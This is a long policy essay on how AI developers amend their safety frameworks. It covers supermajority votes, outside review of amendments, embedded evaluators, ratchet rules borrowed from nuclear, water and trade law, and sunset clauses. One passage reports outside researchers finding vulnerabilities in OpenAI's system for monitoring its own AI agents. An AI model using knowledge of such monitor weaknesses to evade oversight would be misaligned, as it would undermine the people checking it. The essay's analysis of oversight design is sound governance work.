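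Part of her case, as a reviewer sums it up in The New Republic's *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, is that supermajorities ought to be suspect in a political community that respects all its voters equally. A related mathematical result, May's theorem, shows that only majority rule meets four conditions for group decisions. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* singles out two of them, treating every voter alike and treating both outcomes alike. A supermajority rule fails to treat the outcomes alike. If six of seven directors must approve loosening a red line, the old red line stays whether five directors support the change or five oppose it.

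This objection seems weaker for a company than for a country. Directors have no democratic claim to an equal say over how much risk the public should bear. If wrongly loosening a red line does more harm than wrongly keeping it, there may also be good reason for a voting rule that favors keeping it.

Her objection that supermajorities protect bad rules along with good ones applies fully to companies. If a developer adopted a six-vote rule today, it would entrench its current framework, including any competitor clause and any threshold it has already loosened. A later board that wanted to restore a stricter promise would also need six votes. If each director independently had a 60% chance of voting in favour, the change would pass 16% of the time, the same as a loosening. Requiring six votes only for loosening would avoid this, if somebody could reliably tell loosening from tightening.

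Supermajority rules also give a veto to any large enough minority, whatever its aims. The article *When Should the Majority Rule?* cites Schwartzberg's observation that the people who benefit from such arrangements have often been powerful, including slaveholders. If a seven-member board needs six votes to change a red line, two directors who represent investors could block an urgent tightening after a security breach. They could also agree to the change only in return for something unrelated, such as an earlier share sale.

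In an interview with the student-run CMC Forum, Schwartzberg suggests that a better way to protect a particular group is to give it a veto over a limited set of decisions, such as a veto for an Indigenous group over its water rights. A supermajority rule may not help such a group, because it might be too small to block anything. The people most exposed to a developer's mistakes are in this position, since they have no seats on its board. A trust with a right of consent only over framework changes would be closer to her proposal than a six-vote rule. Trustees with no money in the company would also have less to gain from a hold-up, although they could still bargain for other policies they favoured.

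Melissa Schwartzberg accepts that some bias towards existing rules is justified, because people need to plan their lives. For constitutional amendments, she favours majority votes separated in time, followed by ratification, over supermajorities. The legal scholar Eric Posner objects in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many* that this also favours existing rules, so it differs less from a supermajority requirement than it appears to.

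In the seven-director example, a loosening has a 71% chance of passing one simple-majority vote. If it must pass two such votes and the directors decide afresh each time, its chance falls to 50%, not far above the 42% for a single vote with a five-vote threshold. If no director changes their mind between the votes, its chance stays at 71%. Requiring two votes therefore stops changes whose support fades, while a five-vote threshold stops changes with narrow support, even if that support would have lasted for years.

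## Outside review before a change takes effect

A board that votes twice on loosening a red line still depends on what executives tell it. An outside reviewer could check the executives' account before the vote. Outsiders already test AI models and comment on developers' risk assessments. Reviewing an amendment is a different and mostly smaller job, because the reviewer compares two texts and asks why the company wants the change.

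### What a reviewer of an amendment would do

Anthropic's July 2026 revision, version 3.4, is a good example because the company itemised the changes. Suppose an outside reviewer had received the draft in early June, with every difference from version 3.3 marked. This would not have been a big change for Anthropic, which shared drafts of a risk report with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

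The reviewer would first use the comparison to classify each change as a loosening or a tightening, without relying on the company's description. The table shows how a reviewer might have classified the five changes that Anthropic listed.

| Change in version 3.4 | Likely direction | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or slowing progress doesn't cross the AI research threshold | Loosening | Would any model now in training cross the old threshold but not the new one? |
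| At least 200 employees, instead of all with regular clearance, see unredacted Risk Reports | Loosening | How many people lose access, and has anything leaked? |
| A Risk Report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication | Loosening | Which models would the next report leave out? |
| Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a public report | Tightening | Does this require anything new? Anthropic says its previous report already complied. |
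| Different outside reviewers may each see different parts of a Risk Report | Disputable; Anthropic calls it a clarification | Who checks an argument that runs across several parts? |

The reviewer would then test the company's reasons against its evidence. METR (2026) did this in May for part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If Anthropic had used the same survey to justify raising a threshold, a reviewer could have pointed out these problems before the board voted.

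The reviewer would also need to know which models the company was training and when it planned to release them. Anthropic relaxed its insider-theft standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and anyone with the launch calendar would have noticed the timing. The July 2026 case is less clear. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic finished training an internal model, codenamed Model 2, the same month, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The new exclusion probably made little difference, because it covers only constant or slowing progress, and METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. But METR published that estimate in November, four months after the amendment.

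CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR has proposed that developers let outside evaluators interview staff in private. Such interviews would probably help even more in reviewing an amendment than in evaluating a model, because documents may not show which team asked for a change, or why.

Finally, the reviewer would publish an opinion before the change took effect, listing the commitments that the company was loosening, judging whether the evidence supported the company's reasons, and naming any launch that would benefit. The reviewer could discuss the new text freely because the company is about to publish it anyway, but the evidence might be secret. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the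 evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable worry, but readers of a similarly redacted opinion on an amendment would have to take much of it on trust.

### Advice or a veto

METR's review in May shows what an advisory reviewer can achieve. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic was expected to revise the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could see the difference.

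So METR seems to have improved the report even though it had no power to reject it. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, and Anthropic had already released the model, so the company gave up little by accepting the criticism. A reviewer who told Anthropic shortly before a launch not to loosen a red line would be asking for much more.

To compare advice with a veto, suppose a reviewer objects to 60% of bad changes and 10% of good ones. If its objections are only advice and the board follows half of them, the review stops 30% of bad changes and 5% of good ones. If its objections are binding, the review stops 60% of bad changes and 10% of good ones.

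This assumes the reviewer behaves the same way with a veto as when only giving advice. A reviewer who can block a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars may well become more cautious about objecting, and the company will care much more about who gets the job. In the example, a veto would still stop more bad changes than advice unless it made the reviewer less than half as willing to object. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a timid reviewer with a veto can stop more bad changes than a frank one whom the board often ignores.

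A company that won't accept a veto could attach some other consequence to an objection. At Anthropic, for example, an objection could mean that the change needs the consent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) or must wait another 90 days. The reviewer then wouldn't have to decide anything alone, and the board couldn't simply ignore the objection.

The company must not be able to call off either kind of review. In the pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any participating developer could withdraw partway through for any reason, which may have been necessary to get companies to take part. But if a company could withdraw from the review of an amendment, it could do so when the reviewer's questions became awkward and adopt the change anyway. A framework could prevent this by allowing a change only after the reviewer has published an opinion,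 whether or not the opinion supports the change.

### What Anthropic's reviewers cover

None of Anthropic's changelog entries for its eight revisions mentions outside review before the company adopted the change. Anthropic says it changed the AI research threshold in July because of issues that had "come up in discussion", but doesn't say with whom. Outsiders may have advised privately on this or other drafts, but private advice doesn't help the public and may not help the trustees.

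Anthropic's formal external review applies to Risk Reports and is required only for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models. GovAI considered these conditions narrow and thought Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework" the rest of the time. Anthropic has since let the LTBT request reviews and approve the reviewers, which partly addresses this criticism.

Much of this procedure would suit amendments. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and they should have incentives to be candid. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The timing would need to change, since a board could approve an amendment before the comments arrived. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing external reviews before the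 board and the LTBT begin theirs.

Reviewers of Risk Reports can comment on an amendment only after it is made. METR reviewed the August report's chapters on automated research and on misaligned AI systems, and the nonprofit SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Someone reviewing one of these chapters will see the new threshold for its subject, but won't necessarily look at changes to the company's governance, such as the reduced access to unredacted reports.

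The yearly outside check of Anthropic's procedures comes later still, and it doesn't consider whether an amendment was wise.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive made a much broader commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models and the processes used to train them.

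He compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is helpful, but embedded evaluators check a developer against commitments that it wrote and can amend, whereas a bank can't rewrite the rules its supervisors enforce. If a company deleted its promise to isolate its most sensitive networks, an evaluator who checked its compliance the next day would find nothing wrong.

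Anthropic began to carry out the pledge on 15 October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also created two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those at the middle level do not. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

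METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic may require certain narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Loosening a red line could reasonably count as a practice, so METR could probably criticise an amendment after its adoption. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues, so METR might also hear about an amendment beforehand. But Anthropic hasn't promised to show METR draft amendments or to wait for its opinion. Adding that promise would be the simplest way to create an amendment review, since the reviewers already have desks at Anthropic.

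The publication terms have improved quickly. METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October under terms agreed earlier, which let Anthropic veto or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. However, the review relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see more also see more that they can't publish, and the November assessment, which went much deeper over 11 weeks, was heavily redacted.

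OpenAI made a matching pledge. In October a METR employee and another from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. The test was serious, but it covered one safeguard and lasted only three weeks. Mowshowitz's early-December essay, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both companies for letting evaluators in but argues that neither was providing the full access it had promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

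### Auditors and audit laws

Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, by the time it gave METR's team access in mid-October. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet the pledge, as Anthropic describes it, by hiring a firm to test its models without showing the firm a draft of its safety framework.

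In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to get a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which is a much weaker duty.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including compulsory testing and auditing. According to the summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), government bodies or auditors they authorised would examine developers, and authorities could stop a company from releasing, training or internally using a model that posed unacceptable risks. Authorities could also intervene if a model's safety and security fell short of standards for its level of ability.

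None of the five principles in that summary would require anyone to review a change to a company's own framework. But if the authorities set the standards, a company that loosened its framework would still have to meet them, so the amendment would matter less. If the auditors instead checked compliance with the company's own document, the company could easily pass by amending it first.

Auditors would also need to know which document to check, since a law that covered only Anthropic's separate compliance framework might not apply to the red lines in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

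| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Does it cover a change to the framework before adoption? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external review | Risk Reports | No; a report describes past changes |
| Anthropic's yearly compliance check | Whether the company followed its main procedures | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Risks, incidents, practices and compliance | Not required, though METR may hear of a change |
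| OpenAI's matching pledge | Similar, as promised | Not mentioned in the pledge as reported |
| White House accord | Left open in Anthropic's description | Not mentioned in that description |
| Amodei's proposals for legislation | Models, incidents and safety measures | Not mentioned in the summary |

### What fairness opinions suggest about independence

Companies have paid for outside opinions on their own decisions for decades. When a company agrees to a merger, its board usually buys a fairness opinion, a letter in which an investment bank says whether the price is fair to shareholders from a financial point of view. Boards had good reason to want one after 1985, when the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* that directors had breached their duties by approving a sale at a two-hour meeting without properly informing themselves. The court said that the law didn't require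 a fairness opinion, but having one helps show that a board informed itself.

The bank that writes the opinion is often also advising on the deal, and it may earn most of its fee only if the deal goes through. An unfavourable opinion could therefore cost the bank many times what it was paid to write it. American securities rules allow such fees but require banks to disclose them when shareholders will see the opinion.

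The research is less damning than this arrangement might suggest. *Are Fairness Opinions Fair?* (Kisgen, Qian and Song, 2009) found that 80% of the companies being bought and 37% of buyers obtained an opinion. Buyers with one paid lower premiums, which suggests the advice may have helped them bargain. But their share prices did about 2.3 percentage points worse than those of other buyers when the deal was announced. Investors may have suspected that these boards were buying legal cover, or boards may seek opinions more often for doubtful deals.

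Cain and Denis (2013), in *Information Production by Investment Banks*, compared the valuations in the letters and found that leading banks' valuations were more accurate than lesser banks'. Accuracy didn't depend on whether the fee was contingent on completing the deal, so a bank's reputation may discipline it more than its fee structure does. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where a reviewer such as METR has a reputation to lose, but there are few reviewers to choose from and no later share price against which to check their judgments.

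METR depends little on any one developer for money. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it depends on developers for access, and a company can decline to invite back a reviewer who embarrassed it. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which experts quoted by CNA consider a threat to reviewers' independence. Anthropic reduces this problem by requiring the LTBT to approve reviewers of Risk Reports, and it could apply the same rule to amendments. Appointing reviewers for several years would also help, because they wouldn't have to worry about being invited back after every unfavourable opinion.

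The wording of the question matters as much as who answers it. A bank that values a company at $40 to $60 a share can call a $42 offer "fair", even if a patient seller could have got $55. A reviewer asked whether an amended red line is "reasonable" would have similar latitude, and could honestly approve a series of small loosenings. It would be better to ask whether the new red line is weaker than the old one, and what the company has learned that justifies the difference.

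## Rules that make loosening harder than tightening

Most amendment rules require the same steps to loosen a red line as to tighten it, so if a reviewer finds that a new red line is weaker than the old one, the steps for adopting it don't change. Making every change harder would also delay urgent tightenings.

Under a one-way rule, or ratchet, a tightening takes effect as soon as the board approves it by an ordinary vote, while a loosening needs more time, more people's consent or more evidence. Magic's conditions for raising its thresholds were a limited version of this rule. Loosening is made harder because a mistaken loosening could contribute to a catastrophe, which no later vote can reverse, while a mistaken tightening wastes money until the company reverses it.

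### The two-track procedure

Developers normally adopt a revised framework as a single document, so a one-way rule needs a way of taking the document apart:

1. The company splits the revision into single changes, one for each commitment it affects.
2. It classifies each change as a loosening, a tightening or a rewording.
3. It sends tightenings and rewordings down a fast track, where ordinary board approval is enough. It sends loosenings down a slow track, which might require 90 days' notice, a trust's consent and published evidence.
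4. It treats a change as a loosening if the change is partly looser and partly stricter, or if its direction is unclear.

For the second step, let *O* be the set of situations in which the old text obliges the company to stop, delay or add safeguards, and let *N* be the same set for the new text. A change can take the fast track only if *N* contains all of *O*. Suppose an old red line covers every model that scores above 60 on a biology test, and a new one covers every model that scores above 50 and can also operate laboratory software. The new line covers some models that the old one missed, but it no longer covers a model that scores 70 and can't operate the software, so the change must take the slow track.

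Zhu also ranks promises by the strength of the duty, on four levels from "must" or "will" at the top, through "aim to" and "may", to "recommend" at the bottom. Moving a promise down a level loosens it, even if it still covers the same situations. He puts plain descriptions of a company's practice on the top level, so "we test every model" counts as a full promise.

His results suggest that different readers can apply such rules consistently. Two other models checked his sample of fifty commitments, and their agreement with him on whether each had been kept, weakened or strengthened scored 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A blind recoding of the 249 hardest cases matched his classification 83% of the time. These readers were all models following his rules, so the figures show only that the rules are usable.

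The fourth step would come up often. Of the material changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 18% moved in both directions.

The share of changes on the slow track would vary a lot between revisions. By Zhu's figures, about two thirds of the changes in Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite would have had to wait, compared with fewer than a quarter of those in Google DeepMind's move to version 3.1.

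While a proposed loosening is pending, the old commitment stays in force. A company that wants to replace one safeguard with another may therefore have to run both for 90 days. It could make the new safeguard conditional on dropping the old one, but then both changes should go through the slower process.

### What counts as weaker at a nuclear plant

American nuclear power plants have worked under rules of this kind for decades. Section 50.54 of the federal reactor regulations sets conditions for operating licences, and three of its paragraphs restrict changes to a plant's own safety documents.

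In the text published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), paragraph (a) covers quality assurance, the checks that a plant's parts and work meet the required standard. The operator can change its quality assurance programme freely as long as it doesn't reduce the commitments the NRC has accepted. Changes that do reduce them need approval before they take effect, but they count as accepted if the NRC hasn't replied within 60 days. Some changes don't count as reductions, such as deleting passages that merely duplicate standards the operator has already committed to, or reorganising staff if the people who check quality remain sufficiently independent of cost and schedule.

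Paragraph (p) requires prior approval for changes that would make a security plan less effective. Paragraph (q) does the same for emergency plans, and its test is the most useful for AI developers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2011) amended its emergency rules so that a change counts as reducing effectiveness if the plant loses the ability to carry out an emergency planning function. A parallel rule for newer kinds of reactor, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), defines such a function as a capability or resource needed to prepare for and respond to a radiological emergency.

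The test therefore concerns what the plant can do. An operator could cut a post from its emergency plan if the remaining staff could still do the work in time, but a small rewording that left nobody responsible for warning the public would be a reduction. A developer could likewise list the functions of its framework, such as detecting dangerous abilities before release or preventing model theft, and ask whether a change makes the framework worse at any of them. This test would let the developer replace an outdated safeguard quickly, but it would also leave more room for optimistic claims, because judging whether a framework still performs its functions takes expertise that comparing two texts does not.

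Nuclear plant operators classify their own changes to emergency plans. If they make a change without approval, they must keep an analysis showing that it didn't reduce the plan's effectiveness, and report the change within 30 days after it takes effect. NRC inspectors can later disagree and cite the operator for a violation. An AI developer that classified its own changes would have no inspector to check its decisions, so it would need to give someone else, such as its trust, the power to move a change to the slow track.

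The approval requirement has been in place for decades, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can rewrite it. *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, a draft on the NRC's website, would remove the reduction-in-effectiveness test and let operators make all these changes without prior approval. Operators would still have to report changes and keep the records for the life of the plant. This is only a draft, but a plant operator could not have adopted it alone. A developer with a one-way rule in its own framework is both operator and regulator, so the rule must also apply to its own deletion, or the developer could simply delete it. The same is true of a notice period or a supermajority requirement.

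### Ratchets in water, climate and trade law

The US Clean Water Act uses permits lasting up to five years to limit what factories and sewage works can discharge. Since 1987 its anti-backsliding rule has generally prevented a renewed permit from having weaker limits than the last one. It is fairly easy to tell whether a limit is weaker when both limits are numbers, such as milligrams of a pollutant per litre.

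The Act has several exceptions. A regulator can relax a limit if the plant has changed substantially, if the original permit contained a technical mistake, or if the operator installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still couldn't meet the limit. It can also do so if new information would have justified a weaker limit when the permit was issued, but revised regulations, guidance and test methods don't count as new information. Even when an exception applies, the permit must still meet current national standards and protect water quality.

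The rule has so many exceptions that in practice it mostly restricts the reasons for loosening. A similar rule would suit AI developers because it would distinguish changes based on what a company has learned from changes made under pressure. A company could loosen a red line if new tests showed that it had misjudged a risk, but not just by announcing that its understanding had improved.

The Paris Agreement has a much weaker ratchet. Under Article 4.11, a country may adjust its national climate plan at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". The treaty doesn't define ambition, each country judges its own plan, and the compliance committee can't punish anyone. Lawyers have disagreed about whether the article forbids a country from weakening its plan.

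The Paris Agreement's wording did little to stop Brazil from loosening its climate target. In 2020 Brazil kept its target of cutting emissions to 43% below their 2005 level by 2030, but raised its estimate of the 2005 level from about 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes. This increased the emissions allowed in 2030 from about 1.2 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Brazil went back to roughly the original amount in 2023, after heavy criticism. Countries can also avoid the ratchet by leaving the agreement, as the United States has done twice.

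Ratchets in trade agreements are stricter. Under the CPTPP, a trade pact among countries mostly around the Pacific, each member lists existing laws that break the pact's rules on foreign investment. It may keep and amend these laws, but an amendment can't make a law less compatible with the rules than it was immediately before. If a country raises its limit on foreign ownership of banks from 30% to 49%, it can't go back to 30%.

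Other governments, and often foreign investors, can take a country to arbitration for breaking such rules. The earlier North American trade agreement, NAFTA, had a similar clause. Canada had listed as an exception a law that made offshore oil companies spend money on local research, and a regulator later set minimum amounts in guidelines issued under that law. In 2012 a majority of an arbitral tribunal found that the exception didn't cover the guidelines, and Canada had to pay compensation. Canada had increased the burden through a lower-ranking document without changing the listed law, and a developer could do the same with an internal standard.

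The trade rules have probably held better than the Paris article largely because people who lose money from a breach can bring a case. The people who would be harmed by a weaker red line usually can't bring one, and most of them wouldn't know it had changed.

### Three past changes on two tracks

The table applies the procedure to three of the changes to red lines described earlier. Two of them contain several changes each.

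| Revision | Single change | Direction | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, insider theft | More insiders fall outside the security standard | Loosening | Slow |
| Anthropic 3.0, AI research threshold | Lower of two thresholds removed | Loosening | Slow |
| | Duty to make an "affirmative case" becomes an industry recommendation | Loosening | Slow |
| | Security against theft by states becomes an industry recommendation | Loosening | Slow |
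| | Risk Reports and Roadmap goals added | Tightening | Fast |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, AI research threshold | "Can or has been used" becomes "has been used" | Loosening | Slow |
| | "e.g. 2x" removed | Doubtful | Slow |
| | "2020–2024 rates" becomes "historical rates" | Doubtful | Slow |

The change to Anthropic's insider footnote is the easiest to classify as a loosening, because the new version protects against fewer people. Anthropic called it a minor revision on its policy page, but the procedure depends only on the change's direction. The change may have been larger than the wording suggests, because the footnote in version 2.2 defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. With 90 days' notice from 14 May 2025, the change would have taken effect on 12 August, nearly twelve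 weeks after the launch of Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite replaced its two AI research thresholds with one, which GovAI points out matches Anthropic's previous definition of the higher threshold. A model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and so cross the old lower threshold, without doubling the pace of AI progress as the remaining threshold requires.

Anthropic could argue that the package as a whole was an improvement because it added Risk Reports. Under the two-track procedure, it could have started the reports at once, but the lower threshold would have stayed in force until 25 May 2026. If a model had crossed that threshold before then, Anthropic would still have had to make its affirmative case.

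Google DeepMind's change is the clearest loosening of the three. The removal of "2x" got most of the attention, but the company also dropped "can" from the same sentence. A model used to cross the line if it was able to speed up AI progress substantially, but now somebody must already have used it to do so, by which point it may be too late to add safeguards.

Removing "2x" is hard to classify even under Zhu's rules. Dropping an example doesn't normally count as a weakening, but he coded this change as one because it removed the only number in the threshold. Both positions are defensible, and treating doubtful changes as loosening by default avoids having to choose. DeepMind could still have made the change after waiting and giving its reasons.

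### Why a company might hesitate to tighten

The main objection to one-way rules is that companies will hesitate to make commitments they can't easily loosen later. Soviet planners had the same problem. They raised a factory's target whenever it did well, so managers learned to do less than they could.

An example shows when this is likely to matter. Suppose a new safeguard costs $2 million a month and has a 30% chance of proving useless. If the company can drop it after one month, the expected waste is 0.3 × $2 million = $0.6 million. If dropping it takes six months, the expected waste is $3.6 million. Suppose a trust must also agree, and that it refuses half the time, which keeps the safeguard in place for another two years. The expected waste is then 0.3 × ($12 million + 0.5 × $48 million) = $10.8 million. A board willing to accept an expected waste of up to $5 million would accept the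 six-month delay but not the requirement that the trust agree.

Developers are probably less reluctant to tighten a red line if loosening it later means a long but certain wait than if the change can be vetoed. A slow track for loosening could have a fixed time limit for some changes, like the NRC's 60 days, or guarantee approval when the evidence meets a stated standard. The risk, as with any veto that has a deadline, is that a busy trust lets a change through by not replying in time.

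The revisions that Zhu traced strengthened or added about 250 commitments, and if the objection is right, a one-way rule might have discouraged some of them. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave a related problem as a reason for its rewrite. Crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Making thresholds harder to change would strengthen that incentive.

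Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), expected the rewrite of Anthropic's policy to upset people who had thought of the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it. Without that ability, Anthropic might well have promised less in 2023, though it has since dropped some of what it promised then.

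A company can also tighten its conduct without tightening its policy. Anthropic made this explicit in version 3.1 of its policy, which leaves it free to pause development whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy doesn't require a pause. A company worried about making a permanent commitment could therefore try a stricter practice first. But it could then drop the practice without telling anyone, which written commitments are supposed to prevent.

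Trial periods are a better answer. The company publicly adopts a safeguard for, say, a year, and the safeguard lapses unless the board confirms it. Only confirmed safeguards come under the one-way rule. Vietnam negotiated something similar when it joined the CPTPP. For its first three years, it could reverse a liberalisation if it gave 90 days' notice and didn't become more restrictive than it had been when it joined.

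Every one-way rule needs a baseline, and Vietnam's exception depended on which one was chosen. If a company compares each change with its latest text, every voluntary improvement becomes hard to reverse. If it compares changes with the framework as it stood on a fixed date, it can experiment above that level but can also abandon everything it has added since. Changes to NRC emergency plans are judged against the current plan, including changes the operator made without approval, so an operator that voluntarily added a monitoring team might later need permission to disband it. For a developer, a fixed baseline that rises when trial safeguards are confirmed would be a reasonable compromise.

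Some reluctance by companies to adopt commitments that are hard to loosen may be worth accepting. If a company refuses a commitment only because it couldn't abandon it quickly under pressure, the public loses a promise that was unlikely to last. That loss could still matter, because a safeguard that lasts six months may prevent a disaster in that time.

### How to get a loosening onto the fast track

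When loosening a red line takes a harder procedure than tightening it, a company has an incentive to disguise loosenings as other kinds of changes. It could split a large loosening into steps that each seem too small to matter. If it raises a threshold by 5% at a time and calls each step a recalibration, ten steps raise the threshold by 63%. A rule can prevent this by requiring each change to be compared with both the current text and the last version that an outsider approved.

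A company can hide a loosening by bundling it with a larger tightening. Before its 2026 revision, Meta would not externally release a model that tests showed had crossed its "high" risk threshold. Now it can, if it has strong additional evidence that its safeguards withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate. The evidence requirement is new and demanding, so a company could present the whole clause as a tightening. Meta openly recorded the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" in its changelog. Zhu coded the change as mixed, which would put it on the slow track.

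Redefinition keeps a commitment's wording but changes what the words refer to, as Brazil did with its 2005 emissions. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework's file without changing the version number. The new file dropped the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that equal the most advanced ones without exceeding them. The thresholds stayed the same but applied to fewer models. The test has to cover definitions, footnotes and statements of scope as well as the promises that depend on them.

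A company can also move a commitment to a document that is easier to change. Zhu found eight such moves in revisions that came with an account of the changes, and the accounts did not fully identify six of them. A move should count as a loosening unless the new document's amendment rule is at least as strict as the old document's. Where the same red line appears in two documents, the one-way rule should cover both. Anthropic narrowed its AI research threshold in the RSP on 8 July 2026 and made the matching change to its compliance framework on 24 July. If only the RSP had a slow track, the company could have loosened the compliance framework first and then described the RSP change as aligning the two documents.

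## Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Once a loosening has passed every check, it normally lasts until somebody persuades the board to reverse it. A company could instead set a date on which the loosening ends. Legislatures do this with sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless the legislature renews it.

A sunset clause can protect or remove a red line, depending on what expires. If the red line itself expires, the company may do what it prohibited unless supporters of the red line win a vote to renew it. If an exception to the red line expires, the strict rule returns unless supporters of the exception win a vote to renew it. If the whole framework expires, the result depends on what the company is allowed to do without one.

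### What happens when nobody acts

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their default. A temporary law ends if the legislature does nothing, while a permanent one continues. The default matters a great deal because passing any law takes time and bargaining.

In 1789 the first US Congress debated James Madison's proposal to add an end date to a law on import duties. Some members thought it unnecessary, since a later Congress could repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that without an end date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. Congress accepted Madison's proposal.

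Gerry's point applies to any company where two bodies must agree. Suppose a developer needs both its board and an independent trust to approve changes, and only the board wants to drop a red line. If the red line is permanent, the trust can save it by refusing consent. If it expires and renewal needs both bodies, the board can end it by not voting, and the trust's right of consent can't prevent that. If an exception to the red line expires, the trust can restore the strict rule by declining to renew the exception. A developer that gives an outsider a right of consent should therefore put end dates on exceptions but not on red lines, unless they are trial safeguards.

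The US ban on certain assault weapons shows how a protective rule can lapse without losing a vote on its merits. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it, but the larger bill containing the extension failed, and the ban ended that September.

### When a deadline forces a real decision

The classic argument for expiry dates comes from Alexander Hamilton, who defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund the army for only two years at a time. He argued that legislators would have to reconsider the army regularly and vote in front of their constituents, and that the opposition would alert the public. Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously correct, because temporary laws may be easier to pass and may get less scrutiny at renewal. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical, arguing that expiry dates don't tend to give lawmakers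 better information or more flexibility.

American surveillance law provides evidence for both sides. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act with end dates on several new powers, and it renewed most of those powers in March 2006. One let the FBI demand business records, and the government secretly relied on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress renewed that power in 2010 and 2011, before the public knew about the collection. Edward Snowden, a government contractor, exposed the collection in 2013. The power lapsed at its next deadline, on 1 June 2015, and Congress restored it a day later in a form that ended bulk collection. The deadlines had forced little reconsideration until critics had new evidence.

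Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, followed a similar course. In 2012 Congress extended it for five years and changed only the date. By 2026, critics could point to improper FBI searches of the collected material for information about Americans, and many wanted agencies to get a warrant before such searches. Congress postponed the April deadline by ten days (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026), and then postponed it again. In June the House rejected another temporary extension by 198 to 218, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

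The deadline had given the law's critics power, but others used it for different purposes. According to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, Democrats refused to support an extension until President Trump withdrew his choice of acting intelligence director. A trustee could likewise use a waiver's expiry to win a concession on something else.

The lapse of Section 702 also changed less than it seemed to. A court authorises the collection for a year at a time, and each authorisation stays in force after the law lapses, as WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) explains. Agencies can therefore continue collecting until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence testified in November that collection had not declined substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* An AI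 developer's expiry clause would likewise need to state what happens to models already released under an expired exception.

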